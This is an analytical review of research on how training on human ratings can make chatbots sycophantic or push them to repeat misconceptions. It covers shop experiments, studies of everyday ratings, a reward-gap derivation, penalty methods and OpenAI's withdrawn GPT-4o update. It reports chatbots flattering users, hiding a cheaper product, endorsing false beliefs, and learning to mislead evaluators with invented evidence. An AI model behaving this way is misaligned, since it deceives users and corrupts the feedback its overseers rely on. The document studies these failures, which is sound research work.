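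This is good evidence for step 2, but the error here has a different cause from the one in step 1. Shoppers had no prior belief about whether a made-up television had 8K resolution. They gave the misleading chatbot good ratings mainly because they couldn't check its claims, not because it agreed with their views. The stakes were also low, because people weren't spending their own money and the median session took just under five minutes.

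Later judgments aren't always better, either. In 1988 Jonathan Baron and John Hershey found that people thought a surgeon's decision to operate was better reasoned when told the patient had survived than when told the patient had died, although the surgeon had known the same facts in both cases. Luck played little part in the shop, because the chatbot either had the relevant fact or could say that it was missing. Luck matters much more in advice about careers, investments or medical treatment, where a rater who waits for the outcome may give a low rating to sound advice that turned out badly.

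### Simulated raters and wider tests

The training results depend on how well a language model can stand in for human raters. Liang and colleagues checked this in ten shopping scenarios, each with 30 human participants. The model preferred the same shop as the human majority in all ten, and its purchasing decisions matched people's 95% of the time. But ten scenarios is a small sample, and a simulated rater that matched the majority only 74% of the time would still match it in all ten about once in 20 attempts. A majority vote also doesn't show how much people disagreed, and the scenarios didn't test whether the model shares people's leniency toward claims they already believe.

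The researchers also tested the shop-trained Llama-3 chatbots on questions unrelated to shopping. On TruthfulQA, a test of common false beliefs, hindsight training led to more correct choices than training on immediate ratings. HaluEval tests whether a model can tell that a text contains made-up information. On its question-answering items, the original model was right 57% of the time. Accuracy was 50% after training on immediate ratings, the same as random guessing, and 58% after hindsight training. In a set of tests called TrustLLM, average accuracy on items about made-up information was 44% for the original model, 43% after training on immediate ratings and 50% after hindsight training. A TrustLLM measure of sycophancy, which records how far answers shift with the user's stated preferences, was 68.5% for the original model, 70.0% after training on immediate ratings and 66.7% after hindsight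 training.

Most of these differences are small, and the HaluEval and TrustLLM figures come without margins of error. The TruthfulQA result is the most relevant to misconceptions, because no customer could have learned from a purchase in the shop that a popular belief was false. If the improvement is real, the chatbot can't have learned the correct answers from outcomes, so training probably strengthened a general tendency to give answers that its earlier training already supported. Learning from outcomes in one area might then make a model more truthful in areas where outcomes don't show whether an answer is true, though two small models trained on shopping are weak evidence for that.

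### Second thoughts after everyday use

*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collected early and later ratings of ordinary chatbot conversations. For two weeks, eight people used a browser extension that prompted them to rate conversations on topics such as homework, shopping and travel, and to rate them again when they opened an email that seemed related. Participants rated 71 of the 182 recorded conversations twice, on average 44 hours apart.

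Trust ratings fell 32 times and rose 8 times, while accuracy ratings fell 20 times and rose 3 times. Only the change in trust was statistically significant (p = 0.045), and that is weak evidence because the researchers tested five qualities. The study also had no control group, so some of the decline may be high first ratings moving back toward the middle of the scale. The researchers didn't check which ratings were right, and they acknowledge that hindsight bias could explain some of the revisions.

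The interviews help explain why people changed their minds. One participant relied on ChatGPT's account of a workplace policy and confidently emailed it to colleagues. A colleague explained that the policy had been repealed, and the participant confirmed this elsewhere and revised the rating. Another participant consulted several research papers after discussing a school project with a chatbot, then raised its ratings for relevance and accuracy. A third had no bad outcome but became more critical because answering the same survey questions repeatedly made them notice how affirming the chatbot was.

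### Approval and regret on Claude.ai

Anthropic has far more data, though of a less direct kind. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for conversations in which Claude might undermine a user's own judgment. They distinguish three risks:

- Claude may distort a user's beliefs, for example by confirming that relatives or colleagues are conspiring against them.
- It may distort value judgments, for example by ruling on who is the bad person in a relationship when the user hasn't worked out what matters to them.
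- It may distort actions, for example by writing a message to a partner that the user sends unchanged but that doesn't express what the user values.

To estimate how common these risks are, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 classify 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. A severe risk of distorted beliefs appeared in about 1 in 1,300 conversations, and the other two severe risks were rarer. The findings about ratings come from a separate dataset of 563,612 interactions from October 2024 to November 2025 that users had marked thumbs up or thumbs down. Of these, 79.8% got a thumbs up.

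Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds got a thumbs up more often than that baseline. The researchers then looked for signs in the text that the risk had become real. The thumbs-up rate was well below the baseline when users seemed to have acted on distorted value judgments or acted against their own values, but it remained above when users had adopted false beliefs.

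This resembles the shop experiment, where approval lasted until people discovered the problem. But part of the reversal comes from how the researchers identified the cases. As they point out, the signs of distorted judgments and actions often included expressions of regret, and someone who has just written "you made me do stupid things" is unlikely to click thumbs up. The exception has a similar weakness, because the signs that a user had adopted a false belief included remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", which are already praise.

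The analysis is also observational. It compares different conversations instead of one person's ratings at two times, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. Users chose whether to leave feedback, and Anthropic warns that they may be more likely to leave it on conversations that were notably helpful or bad. The finding about value judgments may rest on few cases, since the researchers found no such cases in the December sample that had led to actual harm.

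Some of the extra approval may be deserved. Elsewhere in the paper, a grading model faulted an answer for telling an overwhelmed user to stop working and eat something, even though the user had asked Claude to decide. Sharma, McCain and colleagues accept that high ratings for such conversations could reflect a lasting wish to defer to others.

The users who adopted false beliefs matter most to the argument about misconceptions. Some of them ended relationships, sent confrontational messages or lost money, yet most still expressed belief rather than regret. They hadn't learned from these consequences that they were wrong. Someone who believes in a conspiracy can take a broken friendship as further proof of it.

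### Errors that never show themselves

Raters can use an outcome to correct a rating only if they notice the outcome and trace it back to the answer. The owner of a new television can see whether the picture is 8K. The participant learned of the workplace policy's repeal because they had emailed the policy to someone who knew it was no longer in force. If the participant had kept it private, the first rating might not have changed.

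Even in the simulated shop, some faults stayed hidden from customers. One customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and two models had them, one at $770 and one at $950. A chatbot trained with hindsight mentioned only the $950 model, and the customer bought it. The racks worked, so the customer had no reason to suspect they could have paid $180 less. Liang and colleagues present this as a failure of their method. In this form of training, simulated customers learned only about the product they had bought, so a chatbot could still be rewarded for concealing the alternatives. A customer who leaves because the chatbot falsely says nothing is suitable is even less likely to learn that a suitable product was available.

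The sugar myth is harder to expose than a high price. A parent who receives answer A, which blames sugar, may ban sweets for a month. The parent may credit the ban if the children are calm and assume somebody gave them sweets if they are wild. Watching more closely may not help, since the mothers in Hoover and Milich's experiment saw more hyperactivity when they wrongly believed their sons had eaten sugar. The parent might therefore rate answer A even higher after a month than on the first day. Users may likewise credit a useless cold remedy, because most colds clear up on their own.

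Simulated outcomes have this weakness too, because keeping the simulation separate from the conversation can't correct a mistake that the chatbot and the simulator share. A language model that simulates a birthday party has learned about parties from the same kinds of text that say sugar makes children wild, so it may well describe wild children. The rater would then see apparent evidence for answer A.

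*Learning through Discernment* (2026), a paper on models that learn from users' reactions, recommends trusting a user's verdict only when the user can check the result. It adds that later events, such as a returned item or a cancelled booking, can reveal outcomes the user couldn't see at first. But a mistaken belief about sugar may never lead to such an event.

Testing step 2 for such beliefs means giving raters the facts rather than waiting for them to learn from experience. Researchers could have people rate answers A and B, show half of them the sugar trials and the other half something irrelevant, and then have everyone rate again. Neither the shop experiment nor the two studies of everyday use did this. They support step 2 well where a misleading answer soon has visible results, but it remains largely untested for the familiar misconceptions that step 1 is about.

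## How training enlarges a small tilt in the ratings

A parent tells a chatbot that her son goes wild after birthday cake, so sugar must be making him hyperactive. Raters compare an answer that agrees with her and one that corrects her, and 60% prefer the one that agrees. The model that RLHF starts from agrees with her only 20% of the time. Step 4 of the argument is that training can turn a mild tilt like this in the ratings into a much stronger habit. Shapira and colleagues work out when it does by following the tilt from the ratings through the reward model to the trained chatbot.

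### How training reweights answers

The starting model gives each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ with some probability, written $\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)$. Training looks for new probabilities $\pi$ that make this quantity as large as possible:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}\big).$$

The first term is the average reward. The second is the penalty for drifting from the starting model, where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new probabilities are from the old ones. The number $\beta$ is the optimization pressure. Raising it shrinks the penalty, so training can push harder toward high scores. The best possible solution is

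$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z}.$$

Training multiplies each answer's old probability by $e^{\beta r}$, then divides by $Z$ so that the probabilities add up to 1. This can make a rare answer common, but it can't introduce an answer that the starting model would never give.

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, if raters prefer the mistaken answer 60% of the time, it scores $\ln(60/40) \approx 0.405$ points higher than the correct one. If there are only two possible answers, training at pressure $\beta$ multiplies the odds of the mistaken one by $e^{0.405\beta}$, or $1.5^\beta$. A model that starts out giving the mistaken answer 20% of the time has odds of 0.25. At a pressure of 5, the odds rise to $0.25 \times 1.5^5 \approx 1.9$, a probability of 65%.

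| Optimization pressure ($\beta$) | Starting model wrong 1% of the time | Starting model wrong 20% of the time | Starting model wrong 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5% | 27% | 60% |
| 5 | 7% | 65% | 88% |
| 10 | 37% | 94% | 98% |

The raters' preference is the same in every cell. In the 20% column, light training leaves the model more accurate than its raters, though less accurate than it was before training. Above a pressure of about 4.4, the model gives the mistaken answer more often than raters chose it. A model that starts with only a 1% chance of giving the mistaken answer has some protection, since that chance rises only to 7% at a pressure of 5, but most of that protection is gone at 10.

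Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, use the same formula to study what happens to minority preferences. They show that the trained model is sure to match the raters' split, whatever it is, only if the starting model gives both answers equally often and the pressure is exactly 1. Without any penalty for drifting, the model would always give the majority's answer, even if the majority were only 51%. They propose a different penalty that makes the model match the raters' split, which suits questions of taste, such as whether to suggest tea or coffee. On the sugar question, this penalty would stop training from exaggerating the majority but would still leave the model wrong 60% of the time, up from 20%.

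### From a covariance to a reward gap

Real models have countless possible answers, with many different scores. Shapira and colleagues derive an exact formula for how training changes any measurable behaviour $g$. Here $g$ is 1 if an answer endorses the user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}[g] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}\big(g,\, e^{\beta r}\big)}{Z}.$$

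A covariance is positive when two quantities tend to be high together, so training makes endorsement more common exactly when the starting model's endorsing answers have larger weights $e^{\beta r}$, on average, than its other answers. In the sugar example at a pressure of 1, the weights are 1.5 for the mistaken answer and 1 for the correct one, and $Z$ is 1.1. The covariance is $0.2 \times 0.8 \times (1.5 - 1) = 0.08$. Dividing by 1.1 gives 0.073, which is the rise from 20% to 27%.

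The product $0.2 \times 0.8$ has the form $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is how often the starting model endorses the belief. The product is 0.16 at 20% and about 0.01 at 1%, which is why the confident model moves so little at first.

When the pressure is low, $e^{\beta r}$ is close to $1 + \beta r$, and the change is approximately

$$\beta\, p(1-p)\,\big(\bar r_{\text{endorse}} - \bar r_{\text{correct}}\big).$$

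The difference in brackets is the reward gap, the average reward of answers that endorse the false belief minus that of answers that correct it. Gentle training makes the false answers more common if the gap is positive and less common if it is negative. In the example, the approximation predicts a 26.5% share of false answers at a pressure of 1, close to the true 27.3%. At a pressure of 5, it predicts 52%, well below the true 65%.

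Heavy training can reverse the tilt, because $e^{\beta r}$ gives enormous weight to the highest scores. Suppose every answer that blames sugar scores 1, while 99% of corrections score 0 and the other 1% are so clear that they score 3. The reward gap is 0.97 in favour of blaming sugar. From a starting rate of 20%, the mistaken answers rise to 36% at a pressure of 1 but fall to 6% at a pressure of 3, where the few excellent corrections dominate. A few unusually persuasive falsehoods could have the opposite effect. A developer therefore can't predict the effect of heavy training from average scores alone.

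### How ratings produce the gap

The reward gap has to come from comparisons in which one answer endorses the belief and the other corrects it, which Shapira and colleagues call mixed pairs. For each mixed pair, let $P$ be the probability that a rater prefers the endorsing answer. The mixed-pair statistic is the average log-odds:

$$B = \mathbb{E}\left[\ln \frac{P}{1-P}\right].$$

If raters' choices fit the Bradley–Terry formula and the reward model has unlimited data, $B$ equals the reward gap. With just the two sugar answers, both are 0.405.

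$B$ can be negative even when the endorsing answers win most of their comparisons. Log-odds grow without limit as a result becomes more lopsided, so one heavy loss can outweigh many narrow wins. Suppose the starting model has ten equally likely ways of blaming sugar. Nine of them beat the correction 60% of the time, for log-odds of 0.405 each. The tenth also recommends sedating the child, and it wins only 1% of the time, for log-odds of −4.595. The average is −0.09, so the reward gap favours the correction even though the endorsing answers win 54% of all comparisons.

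This exception barely protects users. Training soon makes the sedative answer so rare that its low score stops mattering, while the other nine keep gaining. By the exact formula, the total rate of blaming sugar falls only at pressures below about 0.1. At a pressure of 5 it reaches 63%, nearly as high as in the two-answer case. The exception is also implausible when the majority is large. If the nine answers each won 90% of the time, the tenth would have to win less than once in 387 million comparisons.

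Raters' choices may also fail to fit the Bradley–Terry formula. Shapira and colleagues construct four answers for which $B$ is 0.316 but the best-fitting reward model has a gap of −0.066. They also prove a limit on how far the two can differ. If all the preference probabilities, real and predicted, lie between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$, and the reward model's predictions for mixed pairs are off by $\varepsilon$ on average, the gap is at least

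$$B - \frac{\varepsilon}{\delta(1-\delta)}.$$

If the probabilities lie between 20% and 80% and the predictions are off by 2 percentage points, a $B$ of 0.405 leaves a gap of at least 0.28. A slightly inaccurate reward model would therefore still pass on most of the tilt.

### Picking the best of several answers

A company can use a reward model without training the chatbot further. In best-of-N selection, the chatbot drafts $N$ answers and the user sees the one the reward model scores highest. A larger $N$ means more optimization pressure.

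In the two-answer example, the mistaken answer always scores higher, so the user gets a correct answer only if all $N$ drafts are correct. The chance of a mistaken answer is $1 - 0.8^N$, which is 20% for one draft, 59% for four and 97% for sixteen. For a model that is wrong only 1% of the time, sixteen drafts raise the figure to 15%. Shapira and colleagues give the general result:

$$\mathbb{E}_{N}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}[g] = N\, \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}\big(g,\, U^{N-1}\big),$$

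where $U$ is the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher than the given one. This has the same form as the formula for training, with an answer's rank in place of its score. In the two-answer example, a lead of 0.001 points would therefore do as much damage as a lead of 0.405. With real answers the scores of the two groups overlap, which slows the drift.

### Do measured gaps predict the drift?

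To see how common positive reward gaps are, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions from TruthfulQA, TriviaQA and similar tests and added a sign of the user's opinion. In one prompt, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and adds, "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure." In others, the user challenges an answer the chatbot just gave. For each prompt, the researchers generated 64 answers with an instruction to support the user's view and 64 with an instruction to put accuracy first. Three public reward models, all trained on human comparisons, then scored the answers.

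Agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. The proportion was slightly higher when the user challenged the chatbot, and similar for all three reward models, although the largest was more than ten times the size of the smallest. On most prompts, then, corrections scored higher, and according to the theory, gentle training on those prompts would make a chatbot more truthful.

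The researchers then tested this prediction with best-of-N selection on a different chatbot. As $N$ grew, the selected answers agreed with the user more often on prompts with a positive gap and less often on prompts with a negative gap. The chatbot was also more sycophantic overall after reinforcement learning than before it, though the researchers took both versions from a public release and didn't control the training.

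The best-of-N result is not fully independent of the measured gap, because the same reward model measured the gap and picked the answers. It does show that a gap measured on one model's answers carries over to another's, which must be true for a developer to use the gap as a warning. The measured gaps may also partly reflect style. An instruction to support the user could produce warmer or more confident prose, and the researchers didn't control for length or sentiment. Some prompts contained no false belief. In one, the user asks for the chatbot's favourite colour and suggests blue.

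### Mixed results with Claude 2

Three years earlier, Sharma and colleagues had tested the reward model behind Claude 2, which learned from human judgments of helpfulness and AI judgments of harmlessness. They measured three kinds of sycophancy: praising a text more when the user claims to like it, changing a factual answer to match the user's guess, and repeating a user's mistake about who wrote a famous poem. They tracked all three during best-of-N selection with up to 32 drafts, and during the reinforcement learning of Claude 2 and of another Anthropic model with its own reward model.

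| What the chatbot does | Best-of-N with Claude 2's reward model | Training of Claude 2 | Training of the other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fits its feedback to the user's taste | Rose | Rose | Rose |
| Fits its answer to the user's guess | Fell | No rise reported | Rose |
| Repeats the user's mistake | Fell | Rose | No clear trend |

These results rule out the simple claim that optimizing for human ratings always makes models more sycophantic, but they don't contradict the theory, in which each behaviour has its own covariance with reward. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in testing AI safety, also interprets the theory to mean that the direction of change depends on bias in the comparisons. But because the theory allows both increases and decreases, finding a mixture of the two gives it little support unless somebody measures the gaps first, which Sharma and colleagues didn't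 do. Even with the same reward model, repeating the user's mistake became less common under selection and more common under training. The starting models and the prompts differed, and either difference could change the covariance.

A fall in sycophancy can also hide a reward model's weakness. Sharma and colleagues modified the Claude 2 reward model by adding a request for truthful answers before each conversation it scored. Best-of-N selection with the modified version consistently gave less sycophantic answers than selection with the ordinary one. In a harder test, they drew 4,096 answers per misconception from a model told to be sycophantic. On the hardest misconceptions, the ordinary reward model's top-scoring answer was still sycophantic about 75% of the time. A hypothetical reward model that always preferred the truth would have lowered this to about 25%. Selection couldn't remove the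 remaining 25% because none of the answers drawn in those cases was truthful.

### Sycophancy from other sources

Sharma and colleagues also found that models were already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so reward gaps can't explain all of it. Newer studies follow open models through each stage of training to see where sycophancy appears.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, gave 13 versions of open models multiple-choice questions. When the prompt contained a claim such as "I think the answer is B", every pretrained model already shifted toward B, and a professor's claim had more effect than an unreliable stranger's. But when the user objected to a correct answer, the pretrained models that could do the task mostly kept it, while every later version gave in more often. This change had already appeared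 after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers and no rater compares answers. Later training on preferences weakened the habit in the Tülu 3 family of models and strengthened it in the OLMo 2 family.

Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attribute more of the bias to post-training in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*. They tested seven kinds of misleading cue, including a user's wrong suggestion. Four of five pretrained models switched from a right answer to the suggested wrong one less than 5% as many times as their post-trained versions did. But these are counts, and a model could switch only on questions it had first answered correctly, so a pretrained model that got fewer right had fewer chances to switch. Yao and colleagues instead measured the shift in probability, which can be large even when the answer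 stays the same. Gupta and colleagues also compared only the beginning and end of post-training, so their results can't separate the effects of imitation from those of training on preferences.

Preference training can spread sycophancy without human raters. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, studied OLMo 3, an open model trained by direct preference optimization, which adjusts a chatbot on pairs of chosen and rejected answers without a separate reward model. The rate at which OLMo 3 dropped a correct answer under pressure rose from 12% to 32% during this training. In about half of the training pairs, a large model had written the chosen answer and a small one the rejected answer. The large model was 22.5 times as likely as the small one to give in to a user. Training on these pairs alone produced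 a rate of 35%, and swapping the chosen and rejected labels cut it to 0.6%.

Only 11 examples in the dataset involved a user correcting a fact, and the chosen answer didn't give in to a false claim in any of them. The chatbot seems to have picked up the difference between the two models from many small clues. This fits the covariance formula, in which a behaviour grows if it is correlated with reward for any reason, including that the model that wrote the better answers happened to show it. But it weakens step 5 of the argument, because a sycophantic model is not in itself evidence that raters preferred sycophancy.

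### Penalizing agreement

If a reward gap causes the drift, a developer can subtract something from the reward to cancel it. Shapira and colleagues propose the corrected reward

$$r_{\text{corr}}(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\, A(x,y),$$

where $A$ is 1 if the answer endorses the user's view and 0 otherwise, and the penalty applies only when that view is false. In the sugar example, training multiplies the odds of the mistaken answer by $e^{\beta(0.405 - \lambda)}$. With $\lambda = 0.405$ this factor is 1 at any pressure, and the mistaken answer stays at its starting rate of 20%. A penalty of 0.2 would be too small, and at a pressure of 5 the rate would still reach 41%.

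When answers have many different scores, the penalty a prompt needs is

$$\lambda^* = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{\beta} \ln \frac{m_{\text{endorse}}}{m_{\text{correct}}}\right\},$$

where each $m$ is the average of $e^{\beta r}$ over the starting model's answers of that kind. Shapira and colleagues prove that this is the smallest sufficient change. Among all models that endorse the false belief no more often than the starting model, it gives the one closest to the result of ordinary training. Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would cost too much, so they suggest one average penalty for all prompts with false beliefs. That would be too harsh on some prompts and too lenient on others. Even a perfect penalty only prevents things from getting worse, since a starting model that is wrong 20% of the time stays wrong 20% of the time.

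The method needs a reliable detector of agreement, which is hard to build because users often imply their views and an answer can support a view through the facts it includes. Training against an imperfect detector would also reward forms of agreement that the detector misses. Developers also need to know which beliefs are false, or the penalty will discourage the chatbot from agreeing with users who are right. They could list common misconceptions, but not every false belief that users might express.

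Shapira and colleagues didn't test the penalty, but Papadatos and Freedman (2024) had already tried a similar one in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*. They trained a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to recognise sycophantic answers from the reward model's internal activity, and subtracted its score from the reward. They asked a chatbot for feedback on 300 poems, telling it each time that the user liked or disliked the poem. Under best-of-$N$ selection with up to 32 drafts, the feedback followed the user's stated taste more closely as $N$ grew with the ordinary reward, and less closely with the corrected one.

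This shows that a penalty can reverse the drift, but poems are an easy case. Feedback on a poem shouldn't depend on the user's taste, so nobody had to mark any belief about the poem as true or false. Papadatos and Freedman also warn that probes can be brittle and that their method needs access to the reward model, which outsiders don't have for many leading systems.

### From the user's belief to the rater's

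The theory leaves out much of what happens in practice. It assumes a reward model with unlimited data and training that reaches the best possible solution. It also treats each prompt separately, so it doesn't predict whether a tilt on questions about sugar will spread to questions about vaccines. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that limited data and computing power could change the effects they predict, as could reward hacking, in which a model scores highly without giving good answers.

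A more important limit for the argument about raters' beliefs is that the paper defines sycophancy as endorsing a false belief signaled in the prompt. This definition excludes the original sugar example, in which the user only asks a question.

Their main formula holds for any bounded behaviour $g$, so it doesn't depend on that definition. We can set $g$ to 1 if an answer endorses the belief that most raters hold, and 0 if it contradicts it. Training then makes the raters' belief more common in the model's answers exactly when endorsing it correlates with larger weights. The mixed-pair statistic also carries over, using pairs in which one answer endorses the belief and the other contradicts it. If raters choose the answer that blames sugar in 60% of these pairs, the gap is 0.405 whether they are being kind to a worried parent or following their own belief.

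With a mixed pool of raters, the gap depends on how many hold the belief, and training enlarges the majority's preference whether or not it is correct. In the earlier table of invented figures, believers pick the mistaken answer 82% of the time and doubters 18%. If about two thirds of raters are believers, the mistaken answer wins 60% of comparisons and training enlarges the error as before. If half are believers, there is no gap, and the model keeps giving the mistaken answer at its starting rate of 20%. If only a third are believers, the correct answer wins about 60% of comparisons, and a pressure of 5 cuts the mistaken answer from 20% to about 3%.

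The agreement penalty is harder to extend to false beliefs that raters share. A detector can compare an answer with what the user wrote, but the prompt doesn't contain the raters' beliefs. The developer would have to find out what those beliefs are and then recognise them in answers to neutral questions.

The experiments don't cover this case either, because every prompt that Shapira and colleagues scored included some sign of the user's view. But their source dataset also contains a neutral version of each question. Researchers could generate true and false answers to those versions, score them with the same reward models and see how often the false ones score higher. To attribute higher scores for false answers to the raters' own beliefs, they would also need to know what the raters believed.

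## What models trained this way say, and what it does to users

Step 5 of the argument is that trained models repeat misconceptions that raters hold or fail to catch. A wrong answer isn't enough to show this, because models also learn errors from web text and from training that uses no ratings. In the best-documented case where ratings seem to have changed a public chatbot, OpenAI released an update in April 2025 and withdrew it within days. But that update was notable more for flattery than for factual errors.

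### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI finished releasing a new version of GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including signals for whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. This update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that user feedback probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

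Simple arithmetic shows how this could happen without anyone altering the primary signal. Suppose the primary signal scores answers that endorse a false belief 0.5 points below corrections, on average, and the thumbs signal scores them 1 point above. If the thumbs signal has weight $w$ in the total, the reward gap is

$$(1-w)(-0.5) + w(1) = 1.5w - 0.5.$$

Light training favours corrections when $w$ is below one third and endorsements when it is above. These figures are invented, and OpenAI hasn't published the real weights.

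Before the release, OpenAI's prepared tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good. The company also ran an A/B test, giving a small group of users the new version and comparing their reactions with other users', and people seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions than to the testers' doubts and launched the model, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

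The A/B test was a poor check on the new training signal because it measured much the same thing. It relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so an answer that pleased people while misleading them would have done well in both training and testing. The testers' unease was the only evidence that didn't depend on these measures, and OpenAI had not quantified it.

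OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the Sunday after the release and began restoring the previous version on Monday. It then added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking launches over problems with deception or personality, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned a trial phase for volunteers and promised to give hands-on testing more weight. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would revise its methods to weight long-term satisfaction heavily, but it didn't say it would stop training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

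This episode is good evidence that a company can train on users' immediate approval and get a model it doesn't want, but weaker evidence of how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed. OpenAI called its assessment early and published no comparison that removed one change at a time. The behaviour also consisted of siding with the user, so the episode reveals little about what the model told people who had expressed no view.

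### Wrong answers that evaluators accept

Raters can reward an error they didn't already believe because they fail to notice it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with small models on two tasks with known answers. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program.

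For the reading task, the researchers trained one version with a reward model based on people's evaluations of similar arguments and another with a reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked code with a few simple tests.

They then hired 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes to judge each answer against the passage, and 10 engineering and computer science students, who had ten minutes per program and could run it. They paid more for correct judgments.

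| Task and source of reward | Rise in answers people judged correct | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | Wrong answers accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, evaluated arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Evaluators' approval rose after training, although the answers were hardly more accurate. They spent at least as long on the trained models' answers, so reduced effort doesn't explain the rise. Those answers contained more convincing invented evidence for wrong choices and contradicted themselves less often. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the tests evaluators thought of. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness itself, the resulting models misled people far less often.

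Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later raised a serious objection to the experiment in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They examined the code and found that it cut the passages very short during training. GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from the text that remained. The reward models were not given the passages. The chatbot therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound convincing.

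Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with Chatbot Arena rewards, this time giving both the chatbot and the reward model the full passages. They also used a newer chatbot and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer chatbot, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They didn't repeat the human evaluations or retrain the models in the other two settings. The programming setup had a milder form of the same fault, cutting off about a third of the problem descriptions.

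The people in the original experiment did accept more wrong answers, and the re-examination doesn't change that. But the result is weak evidence about ordinary RLHF, in which developers try to give models the text they need. When the chatbot had the passages, training it on a reward learned from ordinary votes made it more accurate.

The sugar question falls between the broken experiment and the repaired one. The pretraining text for both the chatbot and the reward model probably included reports of the trials, but the raters whose choices trained the reward model hadn't read them.

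### Misconceptions learned from the web

Models already repeated popular myths before companies trained them on ratings. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) introduced the term "imitative falsehood" for a false answer that is likely given the model's training text. A model that predicts human writing well will reproduce common errors, because people often write them.

The researchers wrote 817 questions that some people would get wrong and tested them mainly on models that had learned by imitating text, such as GPT-3. The best model was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. Larger models were generally less truthful. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model described glass and reflections, while the largest said you would have seven years of bad luck.

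These scores exaggerate how often the models were wrong in general, because the researchers built roughly half of the set by writing questions and discarding those that GPT-3 reliably answered correctly. The scores still confirm that pretraining alone can teach a model popular myths.

Post-training has reduced these errors in some models and increased them in others. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) found that the pretrained GPT-4 did only slightly better on TruthfulQA than GPT-3.5 but improved greatly after RLHF, though OpenAI hadn't checked whether the later training data included TruthfulQA questions. In *More RLHF, More Trust?* (2024), the tested models' accuracy fell by an average of 25%, mostly because of supervised fine-tuning, which doesn't use ratings. Both results are old, but they show that we can't attribute every misconception in a finished model to raters, who may even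 have removed some.

### Warmth, AI judges and user profiles

Training a model to sound kind can make it less accurate even when nobody compares answers. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) rewrote chatbot replies from real conversations in a warmer tone, aiming to keep the content the same. They then trained five models to imitate the rewritten replies.

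The warm models' error rates on questions about facts, medicine and conspiracy theories were 7.4 percentage points higher on average than the original models'. On TruthfulQA, the increase was 8.4 points. The gap between the warm and original models was 11 points when users stated a false belief, and it was also unusually wide when users said they were sad.

As a control, the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. Those models stayed about as accurate as before or improved, so further training alone doesn't explain the errors. A general loss of ability doesn't explain them either, because most of the warm models did as well as before on tests of broad knowledge and mathematics.

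Ratings could still be involved indirectly. If raters like warm answers, RLHF may make a model warmer, and the warmer model may make more errors. A rater who knows that sugar doesn't make children hyperactive could contribute to this by preferring the kinder of two correct answers. Ibrahim and colleagues used no ratings, so they didn't test this possibility.

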